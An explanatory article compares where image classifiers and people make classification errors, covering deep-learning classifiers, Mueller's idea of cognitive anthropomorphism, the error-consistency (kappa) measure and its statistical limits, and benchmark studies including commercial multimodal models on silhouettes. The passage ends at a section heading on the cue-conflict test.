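# Differences between human and machine classification errors, and three remedies

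## How people and machines assign labels to what they see

Image classification means choosing one label for a picture from a set of possible labels, such as "dog", "pizza" or "handgun". A program that does this is called a classifier, and people do the same task when they name what is in a picture. A person and a classifier can be equally accurate over a large collection of pictures but mislabel different ones. People who work with a classifier tend to expect it to fail where they would fail themselves.

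Machines can mislabel objects that people would easily tell apart, as a case from Scottish football shows. In October 2020 Inverness streamed a home match against Ayr United through an automatic camera, made by Pixellot, that was designed to follow the ball. Supporters at home missed some of the action because the camera kept following a linesman's bald head instead, according to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020). Pixellot confirmed that it knew of the problem. Such a camera has to locate the ball as well as identify it, and the error here was in identification. A bald head and a ball are both smooth and round, but an attentive spectator would not have confused them, knowing that the head belonged to a man with a flag.

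### From pixels to a label

Nearly all current classifiers use deep learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), who helped develop these methods, describe the usual procedure in a review. Engineers collect a large set of images, each labeled with its correct category. The program is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an image's pixel values into a score for each category. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of millions of them, and the scores are useless before training.

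Training then adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the training procedure runs a few images through the program and measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. It works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with batch after batch of images until the average error stops falling. Finally, the engineers measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of images that played no part in the training. No one tells the program what a house or a dog is at any stage. Anything in the images that helps lower the error can end up in the weights, whether or not a person would consider it part of what makes something a dog.

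For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, the review gives the scores of one network: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, 1.0 for Arctic fox and 0.4 for white wolf. The label with the highest score wins. Many systems also rescale the scores into shares that add up to one, usually with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of category $k$, and the sum runs over all the categories. With three categories that score 3, 1 and 0, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Users usually see the top share presented as a "confidence". It measures how one label scored relative to the others on the list, so a picture of something that is not on the list still gets a top label, sometimes with a high share. Only a check against real cases can show whether answers at 84% are right 84% of the time.

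### Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

Three designs account for most of the classifiers that researchers have compared with people. The oldest, the convolutional network, applies small filters to local patches of an image. It uses the same filter at every position because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, a pattern that can appear in one place can appear anywhere. The first layer of filters typically responds to edges, the next to particular arrangements of edges, and higher layers to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which appear in many studies, are both convolutional networks.

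A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. Each layer then updates its description of each patch with information from all the others, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. A transformer can therefore relate opposite corners of the image in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network has to build up from neighbouring pixels.

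Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million such pairs from the web. It has one component that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. To classify a picture, the user writes out the candidate labels as phrases ("a photo of a dog"), and the program picks the phrase whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as that of the image:

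$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(e_{\text{image}}(x),\ e_{\text{text}}(t_c)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $t_c$ the phrase for category $c$. The labels are therefore no longer built into the network, and a user can change them by typing. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) gives results for this method on ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 categories. Without any training on ImageNet's own labels, a large version of CLIP chose the right one for 77% of the validation images, and newer models reached 83–85%. On a cleaned version of the same images CLIP scored 87% and the newer models 91–93%. A good part of what the original benchmark counts as machine error may therefore go back to the labels that people supplied.

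Multimodal large language models, the chat assistants that accept pictures, write the label as text. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025), a study of saints and scenes in Christian art, found that they often outperformed a specialised network, a ResNet-50 trained on the same collections.

On routine work, a model's design may make little difference to its overall accuracy. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP at sorting scanned pages by type. The best CLIP version labelled 99.14% of the test pages correctly, about the same as the best image-only model. Overall accuracy doesn't show which pages each model mislabelled, or whether an archivist would have mislabelled them too.

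### What people do when they categorise

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020), a commentary by Shane Mueller, a cognitive scientist at Michigan Technological University, is the most common starting point for comparing machine classification with human psychology. It lists some two dozen properties of human classification, each with a classic reference, and compares them with the behaviour of image classifiers that Mueller and his colleagues had tried, including commercial services from Google, IBM, Amazon and Clarifai. A handful of these properties largely explain why the machines' answers look odd.

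People and machines often name things at different levels of detail. The same object can be a tool, a pair of pliers and a pair of needle-nose pliers. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in 1976 that people prefer a middle level, which psychologists call the basic level, and say "pliers" or "dog" unless the situation calls for more detail. The ImageNet label set does not consistently use this level. It contains more than a hundred kinds of dog and dozens of kinds of bird, but neither "dog" nor "bird". A network with those labels has to assign a breed to an unfamiliar dog, and a label such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests a precision that the system does not have. For food, the same set stops at the basic level, with labels such as "pizza" and "bagel". Classifiers that train on a full hierarchy can instead give labels that are too general. In Mueller's tests, they commonly labeled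 a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal", which is hard to call false but is not useful. He reports that labels at the wrong level were a major source of the errors his laboratory saw. Some of these errors are arguably faults of the label list, and a better list would remove them.

Psychologists still disagree about how the mind represents categories. On the prototype view, people store something like the average member and judge a new object by its closeness to that average. On the exemplar view, they store many individual members and compare the new object with those. The difference matters for a category like chairs, whose members vary so much that their average may resemble no actual chair. Mueller suggests that some machine failures arise because the network has learned an average where people store separate cases. He does not test this conjecture, and he also cites work suggesting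 that networks are partly exemplar-based.

People often categorize things by theory or use rather than by appearance. Dolphins count as mammals because of a biological theory, hunting dogs are those that point or retrieve, and hammers are for hitting things. People can also make up a category on the spot, such as things to take on a camping trip, and it will have good and bad examples like any other. A classifier has only its training images and labels to work from. Mueller thinks any resemblance between its categories and human ones is as likely as not "smuggled in through human-designed training sets" and owes little to how the program works.

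People also need little exposure to learn. In experiments from the 1970s and early 1980s on which Mueller draws, they learned abstract categories from three to nine examples seen ten to twenty times in all, and in other experiments they could recognise thousands of pictures after a single look. The commentary is now partly out of date on this point. A user of a vision-language model can add a category by typing its name, which is closer to an improvised category than anything available to Mueller. But showing such a model a few examples differs from showing them to a person. In the study of Christian art, a few labelled examples improved results for only two combinations of model and collection, by 1–2%. The study tested models from 2025 on one specialised subject, so the result may not apply to later models.

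People can recognise an object that is half hidden, rotated, reduced to a line drawing or placed against a background where it does not belong. Mueller favours the explanation that they infer a three-dimensional shape and fill in what they cannot see. People also take in the overall form before the details, so they can tell that a blurred figure is a person even when they cannot tell its age or sex. He writes that each of these changes impairs image classifiers, but he gives no figures for how much. Human recognition has limits too. Mueller's table includes findings that it can depend on the angle of view and that a familiar setting helps, especially when time is short.

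### Different errors and unexpected errors

A classifier may make errors on different items from people, or in ways its users do not expect. Identifying both problems requires three facts about each picture: whether people label it correctly, whether the machine does, and whether the user expects the machine to. Comparing people's labels with the machine's reveals different errors. The usual measure is error consistency, the agreement in right and wrong answers beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. Comparing the user's expectation with the machine's result reveals unexpected errors.

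Suppose there are ten pictures and people misread numbers 1 and 2. The machine also misreads two.

| Situation | Machine fails on | Users expect it to fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Same errors as people, expected | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Different errors, expected | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| Same errors as people, unexpected | 1, 2 | none |
| Different errors, unexpected | 9, 10 | 1, 2 |

Machine errors that differ from human errors do no harm to users who know about them, and can even help. A user who knows that the machine fails on items 9 and 10 can label those two herself and leave it the rest, and together they get all ten right. But a machine that fails exactly where people fail will still mislead a user who believes that computers do not make mistakes, and making it more like a person would not help her. People probably confuse the two mismatches because of belief projection, the habit of predicting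 that the machine will give the same answer as oneself. A user who always does this mispredicts the machine whenever its answer differs from hers, so for her the two mismatches coincide.

Real incidents are harder to sort than the ten pictures. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun-detection system flagged his bag of crisps as a possible firearm (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, CNN). Omnilert's system searches images from the schools' security cameras for guns. Unlike the linesman's head, this may not be an error that only a machine could make, because Omnilert's own staff had looked at the image and passed it on. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that it still looks like a gun to most people. The student said it looked like a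 bag of chips when police showed him the picture. The Baltimore Banner later reported that the state's inspector general for education had concluded that the position and angle of his hand, and not the bag alone, had set off the alert.

What happened next depended on how different people handled the alert. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system issued it at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it. They judged that the machine had made an error, and the procedure they were following exists because such errors are expected. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the system's alerts had ever required a call to the police. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23.

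The principal may have trusted the machine too much, or may have missed the cancellation. Omnilert had encouraged high expectations. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes the company's claim that the system distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. The students' lawyers, who sued in November 2026, say the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*; no court has ruled on their allegations. But the principal told investigators about not noticing the cancellation until later, and the inspector general found that users who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could overlook that message. The case shows that some people shared the machine's error and others did not, but it does not establish what the principal expected of the machine, because nobody asked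 before the event.

### Three remedies

Mueller uses the term cognitive anthropomorphism for people's expectation that an artificial system thinks as they do. He builds on an older argument by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon that people treat computers socially, and extends it to how people expect computers to think. Other researchers he cites have argued that this assumption can help by giving newcomers a workable first idea of the system. But it misleads users where human and machine classification differ, and Mueller proposes three ways to deal with that.

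Designers can change how users interact with the system while leaving the system itself as it is. Explainable AI aims to do this by showing users something of how the system reached its answer, commonly by displaying which features of the image counted most towards the label. Mueller doubts that such displays will be enough alone, and prefers interfaces that let users compare cases and try variations until they work out for themselves how the classifier behaves.

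Organisations can train the people who use these systems. Ordinary training covers what a system can do, but Mueller wants it to concentrate on the boundaries where performance breaks down, with examples from both sides of each. A user may still see a person in a blurred picture, but if she has learned that blur can make the machine's answer wrong, she knows when not to rely on it.

Developers can change the AI by training it on new images or by using algorithms that work from an object's shape, as people seem to. Mueller warns that a faithful copy of human cognition would have human forgetting and biases as well as human strengths, whereas people adopt AI systems because they do some things better, faster or more cheaply than humans.

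Of the three remedies, only new algorithms change which pictures the machine gets wrong. Explanation and training are meant to bring the user's expectations into line with those errors, so a training course can fully succeed without making the classifier more accurate. Mueller presents the scheme in a commentary, drawing on the psychological literature and his group's experience with classifiers. He calls the claim that users expect human-like cognition a hypothesis, and he doesn't test any of the remedies.

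## Measuring whether a machine and people err on the same items

If a person and a classifier each label 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, their errors could fall on the same 50 pictures or on two separate sets of 50. Their accuracies alone would not show which.

How often a machine and a person agree is also a poor measure of whether they err on the same items. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) points out that two deciders with 95% accuracy will agree (both right or both wrong) on at least 90% of items, even if they never fail on the same one. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is slightly less than chance would produce.

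### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, error consistency, is a new use of Cohen's kappa, a statistic with which psychologists and physicians check whether two raters agree. Cohen's kappa normally compares the labels that the raters gave. Error consistency compares only whether each of them was right or wrong:

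$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the human and the machine are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies are $p_h$ and $p_m$, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated. The calculation needs a correct label for every item, and the human and the machine must have labelled the same set of items. It does not use the number of categories they chose from.

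Take 1,000 images, of which the person gets 750 right and the machine 800, with 650 that both get right. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 650 | 100 | 750 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two are both right on 650 of the 1,000 images and both wrong on 100, so observed agreement is 0.75. Agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 would mean that they were right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 that their errors overlapped as much as chance predicts. A negative kappa would mean that they tend to fail on different images.

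When the machine is used to check a person's classifications, the relevant number is the 100 images that both got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, there would have been 50 such images, a quarter of the machine's 200 errors. A seemingly modest kappa of 0.29 therefore means twice as many images here that neither the person nor the machine classifies correctly.

In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether networks and people recognise objects by the same method. Kappa provides better evidence against a shared method than for one. Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list in different ways but always return the same result, so identical outputs do not prove identical methods. But systems that use the same method should fail on the same items, so a kappa near zero is good evidence that their methods differ.

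### Unequal accuracy and copied answers

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. In the example, the machine is right on 50 more images than the person, so they must disagree on at least 50, which limits observed agreement to 0.95 and kappa to 0.86. The maximum kappa falls quickly as the difference in accuracy grows. If the machine got 950 images right and failed only on images that the person also got wrong, kappa would be just 0.27.

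Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examine the extreme cases in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If either the machine or the person is perfect but the other is not, kappa is 0. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, which is reasonable because there are no errors to compare. One drawback is that a developer can lower a classifier's kappa by improving it. A machine that becomes much more accurate than people will score as less similar to them, even if it has only stopped making some of its mistakes.

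The same paper offers a more intuitive reading of the number. Imagine that on some share of the images, $p_{\text{copy}}$, the machine copies the person's result, coming out right where she was right and wrong where she was wrong. On the remaining images it is right or wrong independently of her. If the two accuracies are equal, kappa is exactly the share of copied results. If they differ, a correction factor comes in, which for right and wrong answers works out as

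$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the worked example the factor is 0.375 / 0.35, or 1.07, so the machine behaves as if it had copied about 27% of the person's results. The share depends on which of the two is assumed to copy, and would be 31% if the person were copying from the machine.

The factor equals 1 when the person is right on exactly half the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend tests of about that difficulty for comparing machines of different accuracy with people. Such tests make kappa easier to interpret, but they don't remove the cap. A machine that is right 95% of the time can have copied at most a tenth of the results of someone who is right half the time. It is safest to report both accuracies next to every kappa, and to compare the kappas of two machines only if their accuracies are close.

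### How many images a comparison needs

Kappa depends on a fairly small number of images, the ones that at least one of the two got wrong, so it varies a good deal from one sample to the next. Researchers published it for years without any margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one with the bootstrap, a general method that imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the data already collected. For the worked example, a program would draw 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some images turn up more than once and others not at all. It would then compute kappa for that draw and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the confidence interval. If the published figure is an average over several people and several kinds of image, the program has to repeat the averaging in every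 round.

The standard large-sample formula, which should come close to the bootstrap here, gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.35 for the example. With 100 images in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.07 to 0.50, which covers nearly everything from chance to strong agreement.

Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, where a trial is one decision about one image. That is roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that the experiments were meant to detect. Small samples can also bias the estimate downward. If accuracy is very high or very low, some samples will by chance contain no errors, or only errors, from one of the two classifiers, and kappa is then zero. Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per classifier, on a task where accuracy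 is around 75% and no more than 90%. At 75%, participants stay motivated and there are plenty of errors to compare. The correction factor for copying also stays tolerable, between about 0.83 and 1.25 for machines 60% to 90% accurate.

Routine work is often much easier than that. The classifier that labelled 99.14% of scanned archive pages correctly would make about nine errors in 1,000 pages, too few for a useful kappa. To compare its classifier with its staff, an archive would have to pick out difficult pages or collect a very large number of ordinary ones. Picking out difficult pages takes less work, but the result then applies only to difficult pages, and there is evidence that agreement differs between hard and easier images.

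### Wrong labels in common and the human ceiling

If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and the machine takes it for a truck, error consistency counts the image as agreement because both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second measure, misclassification agreement. This is the share of the images both got wrong on which they gave the same wrong label, corrected for chance in the same way as before. In the worked example, both got 100 images wrong. If they gave the same wrong label on 40 of them, and their labelling habits would produce 10 such matches by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

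People can score high on one measure and low on the other. Xu and colleagues found that when images had very low contrast, people largely agreed on which ones they could recognise, but when they failed they rarely gave the same wrong answer. One of the distortions that scrambles local detail had the opposite effect: people failed on rather different images, but when two of them failed on the same one, they very often chose the same wrong label. Misclassification agreement matters to anyone who uses a person to check a machine's output, because different wrong labels at least show that there is a problem, while a shared wrong label confirms the error, as happened when Omnilert's staff passed on the picture of the crisps bag. The measure needs even more data than kappa does, because it uses only the images that both got wrong.

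Both measures are usually compared with the human ceiling, which is how much people agree with one another on the same images. They shouldn't be compared with a perfect score of 1, since people don't agree perfectly either. The ceiling can be surprisingly low. For one set of 80 silhouettes labelled by ten people, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

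Working out a human ceiling requires labels from several people for the same images, which experiments often lack. For the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues had to collect new human data for twelve of the seventeen image sets because the earlier experiment had shown different images to different people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses distorted images to evaluate models trained on web-scale datasets, kappa between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Each image has only one human response, so the data can't show whether 0.45 is far below what two people would reach or close to it.

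### Early networks and the 2021 benchmark

For the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people labelled each of three sets of altered pictures. The first set contained line drawings, the second contained black silhouettes, and the third contained pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another.

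On the pictures with mixed outlines and textures, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, whose designers had modelled it on the visual system of primates and which led a ranking of brain-like networks at the time. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a slightly higher kappa with people than either, at 0.080. But kappa between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S was 0.711, so these two networks erred on the same pictures about twice as consistently as two people did, despite their different designs. The highest kappa in the study was 0.793, also between networks of different families.

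The relation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its kappa with people varied with the type of image. More accurate networks had higher kappa on silhouettes and lower kappa on ordinary photographs, though only two people had labelled the photographs. On the mixed pictures and the line drawings, there was no detectable relation.

Engineers often combine several classifiers and let them vote, hoping that each will correct the others' mistakes. This works well only if the classifiers err on different items. Because convolutional networks agree so closely in their errors, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining them was probably less useful than engineers would like.

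In the much larger 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the models' training data. They included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. Ninety people made 85,120 decisions about these images in a darkened laboratory. The models now included vision transformers, CLIP and networks trained on up to about a billion images, compared with roughly one million for the standard networks.

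They found that the gap in accuracy was closing. The best models matched or beat people on most of the seventeen datasets, and training on more data helped more than any change of design. But people and models still failed on different images, while most models, including some trained in quite different ways, failed on the same images as one another. The researchers were somewhat optimistic, because in many cases a larger training set brought a model's errors closer to human ones.

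People in these experiments saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a patterned image replaced it to interrupt further visual processing. The researchers did this to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, but it limits how far the results apply to a workplace. An archivist or a security officer who can zoom in and look again will make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones.

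Researchers still use these seventeen sets, under the name Model-vs-Human, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports accuracy and error consistency on them. Klein and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original study, reanalysed the 2021 results for all 52 models with the bootstrap. Their analysis supported the main conclusion, that people agree more with one another than with any of the models. But each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data cannot show, for example, that the tenth-ranked model is more human-like than the eleventh.

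The ranking is still informative. Across 10,000 bootstrap rounds, its average agreement with the original order was 0.88 on Kendall's tau. Tau is the chance that a pair of models keeps its order minus the chance that it swaps, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives the figure as 88%, which is tau itself.) Models that are far apart in the ranking mostly stay that way, and the vision-transformer version of CLIP was closest to people. Results were similar for Brain-Score, a public ranking of how brain-like networks are, which uses the same human data. CLIP again led, but any of the top ten models could have been second. That estimate uses simulated trials because Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers.

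The 2021 comparison has another weakness that is harder to repair. In many of its conditions, people and models had very different accuracies, which lowers kappa, whereas any two people usually had similar accuracies. Some of the gap between people and machines would therefore appear even if the same images were hard for both. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on well-matched conditions alone, because each model would then have been tested on a different set of conditions. It seems safe to conclude that a gap exists, but its exact size is less certain.

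### Agreement at different levels of difficulty

Averages over many kinds of distortion can also conceal a good deal. A strong blur may make an image unrecognisable, while the mildest setting of another filter hardly changes it, and the numbers on the two filters have no common scale. Xu and colleagues built one from human performance. They took fourteen of the Model-vs-Human sets and gave each setting of each distortion a score:

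$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}, \qquad l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is a person's accuracy, and the logarithm makes differences near 100% count for more. $\bar{l}_{d}$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the averages of $l$ on the distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of $l$ on the undistorted ones. On undistorted images, the average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 75% therefore scores about −3.7, whether it is blur, noise or low contrast.

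The scores fell into four groups. The first contained undistorted and barely distorted images, and the other three were moderate, severe, and extreme. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, which was left out of the comparison of models. If neither people nor machines can see what is in a picture, both are guessing, and there is no reason for their errors to coincide.

Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if they all saw the same false object. Under severe distortion, their errors varied more from person to person. The ceiling on a model's agreement with people is therefore lower for severely distorted pictures. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people (the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement) by the agreement among people in the same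 condition.

They did this for 31 models. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP were closer to people than vision transformers were. Under severe distortion, convolutional networks were the furthest from people, and transformers were as close as the vision-language models. With heavy blur or noise, kappa between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but this looks like a slip, because the abstract, results and discussion all agree.

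These differences were statistically significant by a conventional test, but they may not be due to architecture. The thirteen convolutional networks include four close relatives from each of three families, so they are not thirteen independent pieces of evidence. One of the nine models in the transformer group, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network. The vision-language models were trained on far more images than most of the others. The transformers were often more accurate than the other models, which may have lowered the kappa they could reach on the easier images. Dividing by the human ceiling doesn't correct for that.

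The change in order is still a useful warning. A convolutional network whose errors are fairly similar to people's on slightly blurred pictures may misclassify quite different pictures than people do once the image quality gets worse. Anyone who plans to use a classifier on night-time security footage would need to test it on footage of that quality.

None of the 31 models came close to the human ceiling overall, but they did not include any of the large commercial models that now accept images.

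### Commercial models on silhouettes

Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models in *More Accurate, Less Human*. The 23 commercial ones included versions of GPT up to 5.5, Claude up to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini up to 3.5 Flash. They used no new human data. Their test of shape recognition reuses 80 of the black silhouettes from the experiments in Tübingen and the answers of the ten people who labelled them. Each model saw each silhouette and picked one of sixteen names.

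Ten people had labelled every image, so the researchers could score a model against the share of people who got each image right. They show that kappa is then a rescaled covariance between the model's success and that share. A high kappa means the model succeeds on the images most people find easy and fails on those most people find hard. They also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer, correct or not.

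Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, who averaged 71.9%. Only four models, all commercial, reached the human ceiling, a kappa of 0.489. The other 30 of the more accurate models had a median kappa of 78% of the ceiling. The table lists the four that reached the ceiling, with some others for comparison.

| | Accuracy | Kappa with people | Gave the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
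| Ten people | 71.9% | 0.489 (average pair) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP (B/32) | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 71.3% |
| SigLIP (B/16) | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 68.8% |

On the 80 silhouettes, Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its answers were much less like people's. Opus 4.6 gave the correct name for 62 silhouettes and the most common human name for 65. Opus 4.7 gave the correct name for 65 but the most common human name for only 55. CLIP, a 2021 model, had a higher kappa than either Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa was 0.38, so a model's accuracy is a weak guide to whether its errors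 will resemble people's.

The cap on kappa applies here as well, so Athreya and Malladi's argument that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary is too strong. Against a person of average accuracy, a model as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 could reach a kappa of at most about 0.85, and one as accurate as SigLIP, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP, about 0.66. Both models' kappas are well below these caps, so unequal accuracy doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does put the most accurate models at some disadvantage.

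The larger problem is that there were only 80 images, less than a tenth of the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. With 80 images, the interval around a kappa of 0.5 between two single deciders would be about 0.45 wide. Comparing a model with ten people at once averages out some of the noise, but all ten saw the same silhouettes, and a different 80 might have given a different order. The authors say that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling, and they claim only parity with people for it. The case for GPT-5.4-Pro is weaker still, because it passed the ceiling by 0.004 and its score leaves out six silhouettes to which it gave no usable answer.

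The highest of 45 noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate, because models that scored well by chance on these particular silhouettes are more likely to rank first.

The sample of ten observers is also small. The intervals allow for the choice of images but not the choice of people, so they leave out the uncertainty in the ceiling itself. To see how typical each person was, Athreya and Malladi scored every observer against the other nine. The average was 0.487, almost the same as the ceiling, but individuals ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 falls towards the top of that range. Opus 4.7 falls near the bottom, but by this measure it is still no more unusual than the least typical of the ten people.

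Two further reasons for caution would remain even with more observers. The silhouettes and the human answers have been public since 2019, so commercial models may have been trained on them. And the 34 models that "beat human accuracy" were compared with people who had a fifth of a second to look at each picture, a limit the models did not have.

The data indicate that high accuracy and human-like errors are separate properties, and that a few recent models seem to have both on the silhouette task. In 2020, by contrast, networks were barely above chance on some of the tests. It is doubtful that this change extends beyond silhouettes, because the same study includes three other tasks and the models' rankings on the four agree only weakly. In one of them, people and models saw three photographs of objects and chose the one that did not belong. When people repeat this task, they match the majority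 choice 86.3% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched it 56.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the closest to people on silhouettes, matched it 40.4% of the time, while a program that always chose the first photograph would have scored 39%.

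## Finding out why a machine errs where people do not

A low kappa shows that a classifier and people fail on different pictures, but not why. The list of labels may be at fault, the machine may have responded to something in the picture that people ignore, or it may have lacked the second look that people give to a difficult picture. The remedy depends on the cause, since new training images will not help a classifier whose only fault is that "dog" is missing from its labels. Experimenters can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the machine's errors go away.

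### Errors of category level

The label list is the easiest thing to check, because the check needs no new pictures. ImageNet labels dogs by breed, so a network that calls an Irish setter a Sussex spaniel is marked wrong, even though a person would be right to call the same animal a dog. Rescoring the same answers with the labels grouped into everyday categories shows how many errors are of this kind. If a network mislabels 240 of 1,000 photographs on ImageNet's own list but only 40 after the regrouping, then 200 of its errors arise because the labels are finer than everyday categories, and only the other 40 clearly need a perceptual explanation.

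There are two ways to regroup, and they can give different results. One is to move the network's top label up a hierarchy of terms. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the specific to the general, and *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* used it to replace over-specific answers such as "otterhound" with "hound". One step up is not always enough, since most people would say "dog". The alternative is to add up the network's shares for every label in a category:

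$$P(C) = \sum_{k \in C} p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of label $k$, and $C$ is the set of labels in the category, such as all the dog breeds. Suppose the network gives a photograph of an Irish setter 30% for sea lion, 25% for Sussex spaniel, 20% for Chesapeake Bay retriever and 15% for Irish setter, with the rest scattered. The top label, sea lion, is still wrong after regrouping. But the dog breeds total 60%, so the network has recognised a dog if we judge it by the sum. The sum is a better guide to what the network picked up from the image, while the top label is a better guide to what a user would have seen.

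*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) used the sum to compare networks with people on sixteen everyday categories. It accepted a category only if its share was above one half. The shares cover all 1,000 labels, so if a network gives most of the total to labels outside the sixteen categories, none of the sixteen is accepted.

Many studies ignore any label that isn't one of the test's categories. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. If a network's top three answers are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the study counts only "cat" and "dog", it records the network's answer as "cat". If the picture shows a cat, the study marks the network correct, even though a user would have seen the answer "rabbit".

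Coarser labels raise almost any classifier's score, but some of the errors they remove are perceptual. A network that mistakes a chihuahua for a Great Dane has missed a difference that almost anyone would see, yet the answer is marked correct if both count as "dog". It helps to look through the removed errors for such cases, or to ask a few people to choose from the same list of breeds. Regrouping also doesn't help when a classifier's labels are too general, as in Mueller's tests, where some classifiers labelled a hammer "product". Those answers need to be counted separately, as true but uninformative.

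### The cue-conflict test

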